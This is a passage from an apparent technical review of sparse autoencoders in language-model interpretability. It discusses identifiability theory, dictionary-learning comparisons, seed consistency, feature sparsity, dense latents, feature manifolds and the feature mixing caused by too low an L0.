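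Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues show that the directions are identifiable, though another dictionary may still split one feature into several finer ones. Their training method replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each latent fires. Each latent has a bias, or offset, and a target frequency. The method periodically measures the share of recent inputs that activate the latent, lowers the bias if this share is above the target, and raises it if the latent almost never fires. Because some features are more common than others, the full version, *Group Bias Adaptation*, assigns different targets to different groups of latents, by default from 10% down to 0.1%. The 2026 version of the paper uses the term *neuron resonance* for the underlying effect, in which latents learn features reliably when their firing frequency matches how often the feature occurs.

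The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with one group, a fixed bias and random Gaussian feature directions, and assumes that the latents train almost independently. Under these assumptions, with enough latents, every feature has a latent that points almost exactly along it after a constant number of steps. When all s active features are equally strong, this requires about m(1/p)ˢ latents, where p is the target frequency. At p = 0.01, that is a million latents per feature for s = 3 and 10²⁰ for s = 10.

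In simulations, Chen and colleagues needed only a few latents per feature. The theorem ignores interactions between latents. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so the others are less likely to learn it too. The simulations agreed better with the co-occurrence limit. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m.

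Nelson and colleagues use a weaker criterion. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, whether or not these match the network's true features. They prove that this holds when both runs reconstruct activations well, their dictionaries satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property described earlier, and the codes are varied enough. Among other conditions, every latent must have some pairs of inputs that share it and no other active latent. Such pairs quickly become rare as codes become denser. If each input activates a random 750 of 32,768 latents, two inputs share about 17 on average, and fewer than one pair in a million shares exactly one.

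Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes. For example, if the dictionary is the three directions at 120° and strengths can be negative, one SAE could describe an activation as (1, 1, 0) and the other could describe it as (0, 0, −1), which share no active latent.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when a network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying features in a recoverable way. They prove that if the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, then at the optimum, the part of its activations that affects the classification is a linear function of the features. With fewer dimensions, the optimum is generally nonlinear, so the activations don't satisfy x = Dz, whichever SAE is trained on them. They then describe two ways to recover individual features from a linear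 mixture.

The first route doesn't need a sparse code. It assumes exactly as many neurons as features, activations that cannot be negative, and a preference for small activations. Feature strengths follow exponential distributions, so nearly every feature is active to some degree on every input. Suppose two features have independent strengths with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron representing one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A neuron representing their sum, scaled to the same variance, has a higher mean and an average squared activation of 3. Average squared activation is therefore lowest when each feature has its own neuron.

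The second route allows more features than dimensions, but requires k-sparse features and a spark greater than 2k. Under these conditions, sparse dictionary learning can in principle recover the features from the compressed activations. Together, the two theorems show that individual features can be recovered from a dense code without superposition or a sparse code with superposition, but neither theorem covers a dense code with superposition.

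### When the learned directions are the bottleneck

Theorems about what is identifiable don't establish what SAEs learn in practice, but we can test this on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random directions with 10 features active at a time, and varied the total number of features from 50 to 10,000. They scored each method by pairing its latents one to one with the true features and averaging the correlation between their strengths across inputs, so a perfect score is 1.

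Iterative inference with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 at every size, while the SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4. To test whether the encoder caused the low scores, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the same iterative inference, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own codes. The scores hardly changed. Adjusting the sparsity penalty raised them a little in some cases, but they stayed far below the scores obtained with the true dictionary.

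At moderate sizes, a classical method that alternates between iterative inference and dictionary updates scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Its advantage must come from better directions, since better inference alone had achieved so little. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones was about 0.2 to 0.35. At this size, an SAE with a ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents on an input with 10 active features, and less than 1% of them were correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

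The TopK SAE did much better with 100 features. In one experiment, its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes scored 0.87 even on combinations of features absent from training. But in another experiment of the same size, it scored between 0.35 and 0.45 regardless of how much data it received, so it is unclear how much weight to give this exception.

The classical method also failed at large scale, scoring about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main unsolved problem, but they trained on only 5,000 activations in this comparison. Only 10 features were active in each activation, so an average feature appeared in five activations, which is very little data for estimating its direction in a noisy mixture. They did vary the amount of data in a test with 100 features, where the classical method's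 score rose from about 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000, while SAEs improved little with up to 100,000.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used a million activations, with 768 dimensions, an average of 60 active features and between 3,072 and 12,288 features in total. In the easiest of these settings, where all features are equally common, SAEs did learn the directions. They failed as the number of features grew. Choi and colleagues then repeated the test of replacing the encoder with iterative inference:

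| SAE | True features | Cosine similarity of directions | Code score with SAE encoder | Code score with iterative inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Better inference helps very little when an SAE's directions are wrong, but the encoder causes most of the remaining error once they are nearly right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly tested SAEs with wrong directions, so their conclusion about the bottleneck holds for those SAEs but not for all SAEs.

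Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested language models indirectly, by training classifiers on eight text datasets, because nobody knows the true feature directions in these models. The classifiers took raw activations, SAE codes or codes from the classical method as input. On the small model Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.2% for both raw activations and SAE codes and 92.4% for the classical method. On Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, it was 95.6% for raw activations, 94.6% for SAE codes and 95.8% for the classical method. The classical method beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and beat raw activations on six.

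This shows that iterative dictionary learning is practical at that size and loses less information than a TopK SAE. It is only weak evidence that the method learns better directions, because raw activations do almost as well without any dictionary. The datasets also don't test held-out combinations of concepts, where SAEs did worst in the synthetic experiments.

### Agreement between random seeds

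Since the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers often check whether SAEs at least agree with one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. They found disagreement in three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to break down activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

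Several groups have tried to reduce the disagreement. Chen and colleagues tested Group Bias Adaptation on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and gave more consistent latents. A plain L1 penalty gave even more consistent latents in three of four comparisons.

Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE to allow negative strengths, penalise overlap between directions that are active together, and give the encoder several steps instead of one. On synthetic data, the modified SAE learned nearly the same directions in different runs. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.61 for a standard TopK SAE. However, the comparison favours the new design because the synthetic strengths could be negative.

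Results on the language model Pythia-160M were more mixed. Allowing negative strengths raised the similarity of matched directions from 0.81 to 0.87, and the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) from 0.40 to 0.63. Adding the overlap penalty and the multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but reduced agreement between runs, lowering the two figures to 0.80 and 0.38, slightly below those of the standard SAE.

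Choi and colleagues went further and removed the encoder. During training, their method, *Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ConSDL), runs iterative inference on every activation, re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the L1 penalty to remove shrinkage bias, and uses the result to update the dictionary. Like Nelson and colleagues, they penalise strong overlap between directions that are active together. ConSDL recovered both directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including some with 12,288 features and some where certain features were far more common than others. This suggests that the classical method's collapse at large scale is avoidable, though Choi and colleagues used more data as well as a different algorithm. Across two vision models and two language models, ConSDL improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9%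 for codes, relative to the average of six kinds of SAE.

Nelson and colleagues call consistency between SAEs a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth. Two SAEs that learn different features cannot both have found the complete set, but the features each one did find may still be correct. If a network has a million features and an SAE has 131,000 latents, two runs might learn different subsets of the true features.

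SAEs can agree with one another and still be wrong, for instance if all of them have the same wrong L0. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, also gives the same answer every time on the same data, but it cannot recover features in superposition because their directions are not perpendicular. Choi and colleagues found that agreement closely tracked true recovery on synthetic data, with correlations across methods and settings of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. But all of these datasets consisted of sparse combinations of fixed directions, as the methods assume. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about activations for which that assumption is false, where a check would be most useful.

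Agreement between SAEs is stronger evidence that they have found the real feature directions when the SAEs differ in more than the random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) consider a network whose activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions, with at most K features active at once. They assume that every combination of K features occurs and that the dictionary of these directions has a form of restricted isometry. They prove that any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions on some input. For example, a smaller dictionary might merge "tree" and "sidewalk" into one direction, but it would then need a second direction to cancel the sidewalk whenever a tree appears alone.

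Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is suitable and its reconstruction error is close to the best possible. SAEs of different sizes should therefore share features. On two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For PCA, the shared percentage was mostly zero and never above 15%, so changing the training text, unlike changing the seed, distinguishes SAEs from a method that is merely repeatable.

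## How sparse are the features in language models?

Compressed sensing and dictionary learning both limit how many features can be active at once, so it matters how many are active in a real model. Counting the active latents of a trained SAE doesn't reliably tell us, because researchers largely fix that number before training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models with a target L0 of 80 or 160. Doubling the target barely changed how much of the activation variance the SAEs explained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used targets from 20 to about 650 for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, with higher targets for larger dictionaries, even though the layer's features were the same in every run.

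Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents match features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, using settings that matched the data. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For instance, a BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when some were much rarer.

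L0 can be higher than the number of features active on a token, because several latents can share one feature, or lower, because one latent can cover several. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 593 latents assigned to a single direction, which had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. One estimate of the true number of active features, discussed in the next section, is around 200 per token.

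### Most concepts are rare

A good argument for sparsity that doesn't depend on SAEs is that most things a language model knows about have nothing to do with most text. To process a recipe, the model doesn't need to represent bankruptcy law, the rules of chess, or almost any other concept it has learned.

SAE latents show a similar pattern. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked latents by how often they fire, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 for two SAEs, so the 10,000th most common latent fires about 14 to 30 times less often than the 100th. If the steeper slope held for all 16,384 latents in that SAE, the least common 99% would still supply about three quarters of the active latents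 on an average token.

An SAE trained to have few active latents will have mostly rare latents, whatever the network's features are like. Rare latents would be better evidence of sparse features if they had clear meanings, and many seem to. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on medical text and found latents for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur. Given only a short description of each latent, a language model made no errors in the test when predicting where it would fire. Yet Shi and colleagues report that SAEs can score 0.87 on such tests with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. So a latent can have a clear description without pointing along one of the network's own directions.

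Peng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Researchers had often seen a broad latent in a small SAE, such as one for a country, split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. If activations are sparse combinations of fixed features, the broad feature should eventually return once the SAE is large enough to represent both it and the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on word prefixes, geography and biological species, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. At every level of all three hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. If larger SAEs only divided their inputs more finely, we would have no reason to expect these features to return. However, the experiments used text-embedding models, and the prediction assumes a suitable choice of sparsity.

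### Latents that fire on many tokens

Rare features can coexist with a few very common ones. Sun and Stolfo call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Their figures imply that an SAE on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B had a little over 100 dense latents out of 16,384. These make up less than 1% of the dictionary, but an average of at least ten are active per token.

When Sun and Stolfo removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE, few dense latents formed. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents still formed. This difference appeared with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

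This links the density to a particular part of the activation space, but that part might not contain dense features. Suppose hundreds of rare features each have a small component along the same axis. On most tokens, at least one of them may be active, so a latent along that axis would fire often, and removing the axis would remove the latent. Sun and Stolfo suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind. Others may span the correct subspace without aligning with the individual features in it.

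Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to one of the opposite pairs mentioned earlier. If a feature has strength u along direction v, where u can be positive or negative, the pair represents it as

uv = max(u, 0) · v + max(−u, 0) · (−v)

Only one of the two latents is active at a time. A single latent could also represent u by encoding u + c, where the constant c is large enough to keep the sum positive and the decoder's offset subtracts cv. But that latent would be active on almost every token, while both latents in a pair can be inactive when u is close to zero. It would also incur a larger L1 penalty. If u is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the single latent's average activation is at least 1, compared with ½ for the pair combined.

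How often a latent fires can understate how dense its feature is. A feature that varies around zero on every token appears as two latents that each fire on at most about half of tokens, so a hundred dense latents might represent only about fifty axes.

Sun and Stolfo sorted the dense latents into classes using automated tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or whole input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
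| Context binding | A topic specific to the current text | Steering usually shifts the model's output to the expected topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Predicts when the latent fires with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
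| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

It makes sense for position to be dense, because the model always needs a rough estimate of its position in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end. It is more surprising that context-binding latents are dense. One pair of them switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another.

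Sun and Stolfo pushed the model's activations towards one side of such a pair and had a second language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the pairs where this worked best, the judge was undecided in about 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction may therefore indicate which of a text's current topics is active, rather than represent a fixed concept. If so, adding more latents wouldn't help, because SAEs rely on each direction keeping its meaning across texts.

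The nullspace latents involve the model's last step, where a matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the activation have almost no direct effect on these scores. Only 0.4% of the last layer's latents had much of their encoder weight in the ten directions with the least direct effect, but 75% of these latents were dense, making up 40% of all dense latents. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, though it barely affected the scores directly. The model rescales each activation by its overall size before computing the scores, so a large value in one of these directions can shrink everything else. When Sun and Stolfo held the rescaling fixed, the effect on confidence became much smaller.

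These classes cover less than half of the dense latents. They are good evidence that some information is present on a large share of tokens, but the remaining latents could represent features nobody has identified, mixtures of rare features, or both.

### What SAEs leave out

If activations contain something that a sparse code can't represent, it should show up in the reconstruction error. Larger SAEs leave less error, but the improvement slows down. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Shi and colleagues give a fitted curve for the fraction of variance left unexplained by an SAE with w latents:

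0.186 + 2.708 · w^(−0.317)

This is about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Extending the curve to infinite width leaves nearly 19% unexplained.

In 2024, Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this error contains. They modelled an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a term Dense(x), which could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit in a few dimensions. The SAE's error then has three parts:

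error = features the SAE has not learned + Dense(x) + mistakes the SAE introduces

They tried to predict the SAE's error from the activation with a linear map. If the unlearned features lie in directions perpendicular to the learned ones, a linear map can pick those directions out. It should predict the SAE's own mistakes much less accurately, since these depend on which latents cross their thresholds.

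Across SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. Another linear regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The error vector was less predictable for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0, as we would expect if these SAEs had fewer features left to learn.

Engels and colleagues called the unpredicted remainder *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers they tested, its share of the activations' variance stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider at a fixed L0. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were slightly harder to interpret. Replacing the encoder with an iterative algorithm slightly reduced the total error but barely changed the nonlinear part.

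Engels and colleagues think that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces, and that the dense component, Dense(x), is mainly in the linear part of the error, along with the features the SAE hasn't learned. They checked this by treating SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced mistakes correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise, so it may work only if real features are arranged much like SAE latents.

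*Resurrecting the Salmon* adds evidence that many of the pieces SAEs miss are ordinary rare features. Its medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of their error. Both results are expected if general-purpose SAEs leave out many specialised features that a medical SAE has room to learn. However, the medical SAEs also had an easier task, because medical text probably involves fewer features overall and the training examples shared a uniform format.

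The 19% floor also doesn't show that activations have a separate dense component, because a floor like this could instead come from a dense code or encoder errors. Shi and colleagues point out that the floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone measured, and that no theorem makes it a limit for other methods. The SAEs used for the fit also had an L0 of about 60. If 200 features are active on a typical token, an SAE limited to 60 active latents will miss some of them, however large its dictionary. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with a higher L0.

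### Features that are not single directions

Some features don't have a single direction. On the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, each day has its own direction, and neighbouring days have similar ones. Researchers call curved, low-dimensional arrangements like this *feature manifolds*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found several in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for temperature, age and colour. Colours formed a curved surface, with hue varying around it.

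These shapes also affected the model's behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. They chose concepts that vary continuously and used prompts in which little else changed, so the experiment doesn't show what share of all features is curved.

A circle shows what happens when an SAE tries to represent such a feature. Let the day correspond to an angle θ, so that the activation contains

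cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of unit length. Four latents, pointing along b₁, −b₁, b₂ and −b₂, can reconstruct this exactly, but two of them are active at nearly every angle. Each is active on half of the inputs that contain the feature. If the feature is present on most tokens, all four latents are dense.

Suppose instead that the SAE can use only one latent at a time for this feature. It has to divide the circle into arcs and assign a direction to each. With four evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is 18% of the feature's squared length. The error falls to 5% with eight latents and about 1% with sixteen. With sixteen, each latent is active for only a sixteenth of the circle. This single feature can therefore look like four common latents or sixteen rare ones, depending on the dictionary size and the L0.

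This can use up latents that might otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents. Spheres in higher dimensions could use more than 10,000. They then modelled how an SAE should divide a limited number of latents between features. They considered the case where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, refining common manifolds eventually reduces the loss more than learning rare features does, and the fraction of latents that find new features falls towards zero. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

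When Michaud and colleagues let the feature's strength vary as well as its angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign, much like the opposite pairs that Sun and Stolfo found. Real features do vary in strength, so this result is a good reason to doubt that manifolds take up most of an SAE's latents. Gemma Scope SAEs also had few latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent, although finely divided manifolds should produce many.

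Michaud and colleagues did not settle which case applies to real models, because they knew neither the true frequencies nor the true shapes. They suggest the slopes measured in Gemma Scope could mean an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula, frequencies that fall as i^(−0.74) would make α negative, which would put the SAEs in the harmless case. That conclusion assumes the latents' frequencies match those of the features.

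Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent the manifolds in Llama. They say that an SAE *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, as the four latents do for the circle. The manifold is *shattered* if separate latents handle separate regions. *Dilution* is a mixture of the two, in which many latents overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold. TopK SAEs captured synthetic manifolds best when they used about four latents per input. Using fewer caused shattering, and using more caused dilution.

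They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with target L0s of 64, 128 and 256. On average, reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which put the SAEs in the dilution category. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A single year could therefore activate several latents. Each latent has a sensible description, but these descriptions leave out that years form a continuous sequence.

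An SAE can divide up a manifold in many equally good ways, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. They tried to recover whole manifolds by grouping latents that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because latents that represent different parts of one manifold can point in very different directions.

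## What does a sparse autoencoder learn when more features are active than it allows?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that when more features are active than an SAE's L0 allows, training changes the directions of the SAE's latents. The SAE therefore misrepresents the features it keeps, in addition to leaving others out.

### Mixed features in synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from features with known, perpendicular directions, which rules out superposition as a cause of errors. Their first model had 5 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They initialized a second SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each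 picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no component of the other three features.

When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the other features, the latents for those features included a negative component of feature 0 instead. Stronger correlations and lower L0s both increased this mixing, which did not occur at zero correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

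Negative correlations are probably common in language, since most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Researchers who steer a model's output by adding such a latent's direction to the model's activations would change several features at once.

The second model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and frequencies falling from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11, although the frequencies they list add up to about 9.9. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were correct.

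### Why squared error favours the wrong directions

To find out why training produces incorrect directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true dictionary of the 50-feature model and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Trained SAEs also had lower error than the true dictionary at other L0s below 11. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the true dictionary would look worse.

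For example, suppose two features have perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ as their directions, and each is active on 60% of inputs, independently and with strength 1. Both are then active on 36% of inputs, and each is active alone on 24%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. It has no biases, and it is *tied*, meaning its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. If those directions are f₁ and f₂, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.36.

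Now rotate the first latent towards f₂ by an angle θ, so that its direction is cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂. When feature 1 is active alone, the squared error rises from 0 to sin²θ. When both features are active, it falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. The second latent still handles feature 2 alone without error. The average is

0.24 sin²θ + 0.36 (1 − sin 2θ)

For small θ, the first term grows in proportion to θ² while the second shrinks by an amount proportional to θ, so a little mixing always reduces the error. The best angle is about 36°, where the error is 0.10, less than a third of the error with the correct directions.

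Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about tied SAEs without biases. The first covers two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together and an SAE that can use one latent at a time. The SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the two features. The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE. Let A be the event that latent i fires while another active feature, j, is shut out by the limit. If A ever happens, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, because tilting latent i slightly towards feature j changes the expected error at the rate

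−2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. Both are positive when A happens, so the error falls. This explains why the SAE in the first experiment left the correct solution even though it started there.

However, the formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that meet its condition, including independent and negatively correlated ones. The experiments found no mixing between independent features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the expectation becomes negative for negatively correlated features, but a product of two positive strengths can't have a negative average. A more likely explanation is that the trained SAEs had biases and the SAEs in the theorem did not.

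### Too few latents in total

The role of the bias is easier to see when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this case in *Feature Hedging*, starting with two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent.

Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Let q₁ be the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is, and q₀ the probability when feature 1 is not. The SAE can make only two guesses about feature 2, one for when the latent is on and one for when it is off. The guesses with the lowest squared error are q₁ and q₀. The decoder's offset can supply q₀ on every input, so the latent only has to supply the difference, and its direction becomes

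f₁ + (q₁ − q₀) f₂

The mixing therefore has the same sign as the correlation and is zero when the features are independent. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in training. When feature 2 was independently active on 20% of inputs, the latent matched feature 1 and the offset contained feature 2 with a strength of 0.2. When feature 2 was active on 20% of the inputs containing feature 1 and on no others, the latent's component of feature 2 was about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1. The formula gives a fifth, but it leaves out any mixing in the encoder.

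Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. The same reasoning applies when feature 2 has its own latent but a low L0 prevents that latent from firing. Adding a second latent eliminated hedging in the two-feature model, even with correlated features, but the SAEs in the 50-feature model already had 50 latents, so they needed a higher L0 instead. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for those 50 features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained components of the other 25 features.

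A strong L1 penalty can prevent some hedging. If a latent for feature 1 contains a positive component of feature 2, it also fires when feature 2 is active alone, which the penalty discourages. The penalty doesn't help if feature 2 never occurs alone or if the component is negative.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old latents moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with a random space of the same size. In one case, a new latent for web page stylesheets removed part of an old latent for the HTML attribute that links to them. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, but some remained even with 65,536 latents. L0 made less difference, as we would expect, because the measure detects only the mixing that extra latents can remove.

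### Estimating the right L0

It seems safer to set L0 too high than too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model, gradually changing L0 to the correct value of 11 and then holding it there for the last 5,000 steps. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because the mixed directions are a local minimum.

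To estimate the right L0 when the features are unknown, they propose the *decoder pairwise cosine similarity*, c_dec, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of each pair of latents. If latents i and j both contain some of the same extra feature, with weights γᵢ and γⱼ, and their directions are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0, and this was still roughly true when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

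Correct directions also overlap under superposition. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so the change in c_dec with L0 matters, not its level. The method also assumes that directions are similar mainly because of mixing. If a network represents related concepts with similar directions, as with the days of the week, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest c_dec.

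Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0s, and tested each SAE on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. For both models, c_dec rose sharply at low L0, and probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where the rise began. c_dec had a clear minimum in the Llama layer but a long, nearly flat region in the Gemma layer. In a different Gemma layer, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

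The agreement between c_dec and probing is fairly good evidence that the L0 of these SAEs is too low, but weaker evidence that 200 features are active on a typical token. The experiment with 25 latents suggests that the best L0 depends on how many features the dictionary can hold, so the true number of active features could be higher than 200. It could also be lower if several latents share one curved feature.

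There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly latents' directions aligned with arbitrary activations, which should be weak if there is little mixing. At an L0 of 750, most alignments were weaker than at 200, but a group of them were very strong. They suspect that some latents were firing too often and others still too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. On the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs also reached an L0 close to 11 under a wide range of sparsity penalties.

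For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the rough limits given earlier are 570 active features for sparse optimisation and 35 for linear readout. An estimate of 200 active features is below the first limit but far above the second. Raising an SAE's L0 to 200 would let it use enough latents, but its encoder might still choose the wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out L0s that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, and that it tracks probing results less closely at high L0. They tested only a few layers and did not consider features without fixed directions. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The right L0 is also not enough on its own, since most of the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* failed with settings that matched the data.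 That test used thousands of features, as do synthetic benchmarks such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), so success with 50 features may not hold at that scale.

### Do features have to be extremely sparse?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that, whatever the L0, SAEs generally can't recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Their theory covers a tied SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, and assumes that features are independent and each is inactive with probability S.

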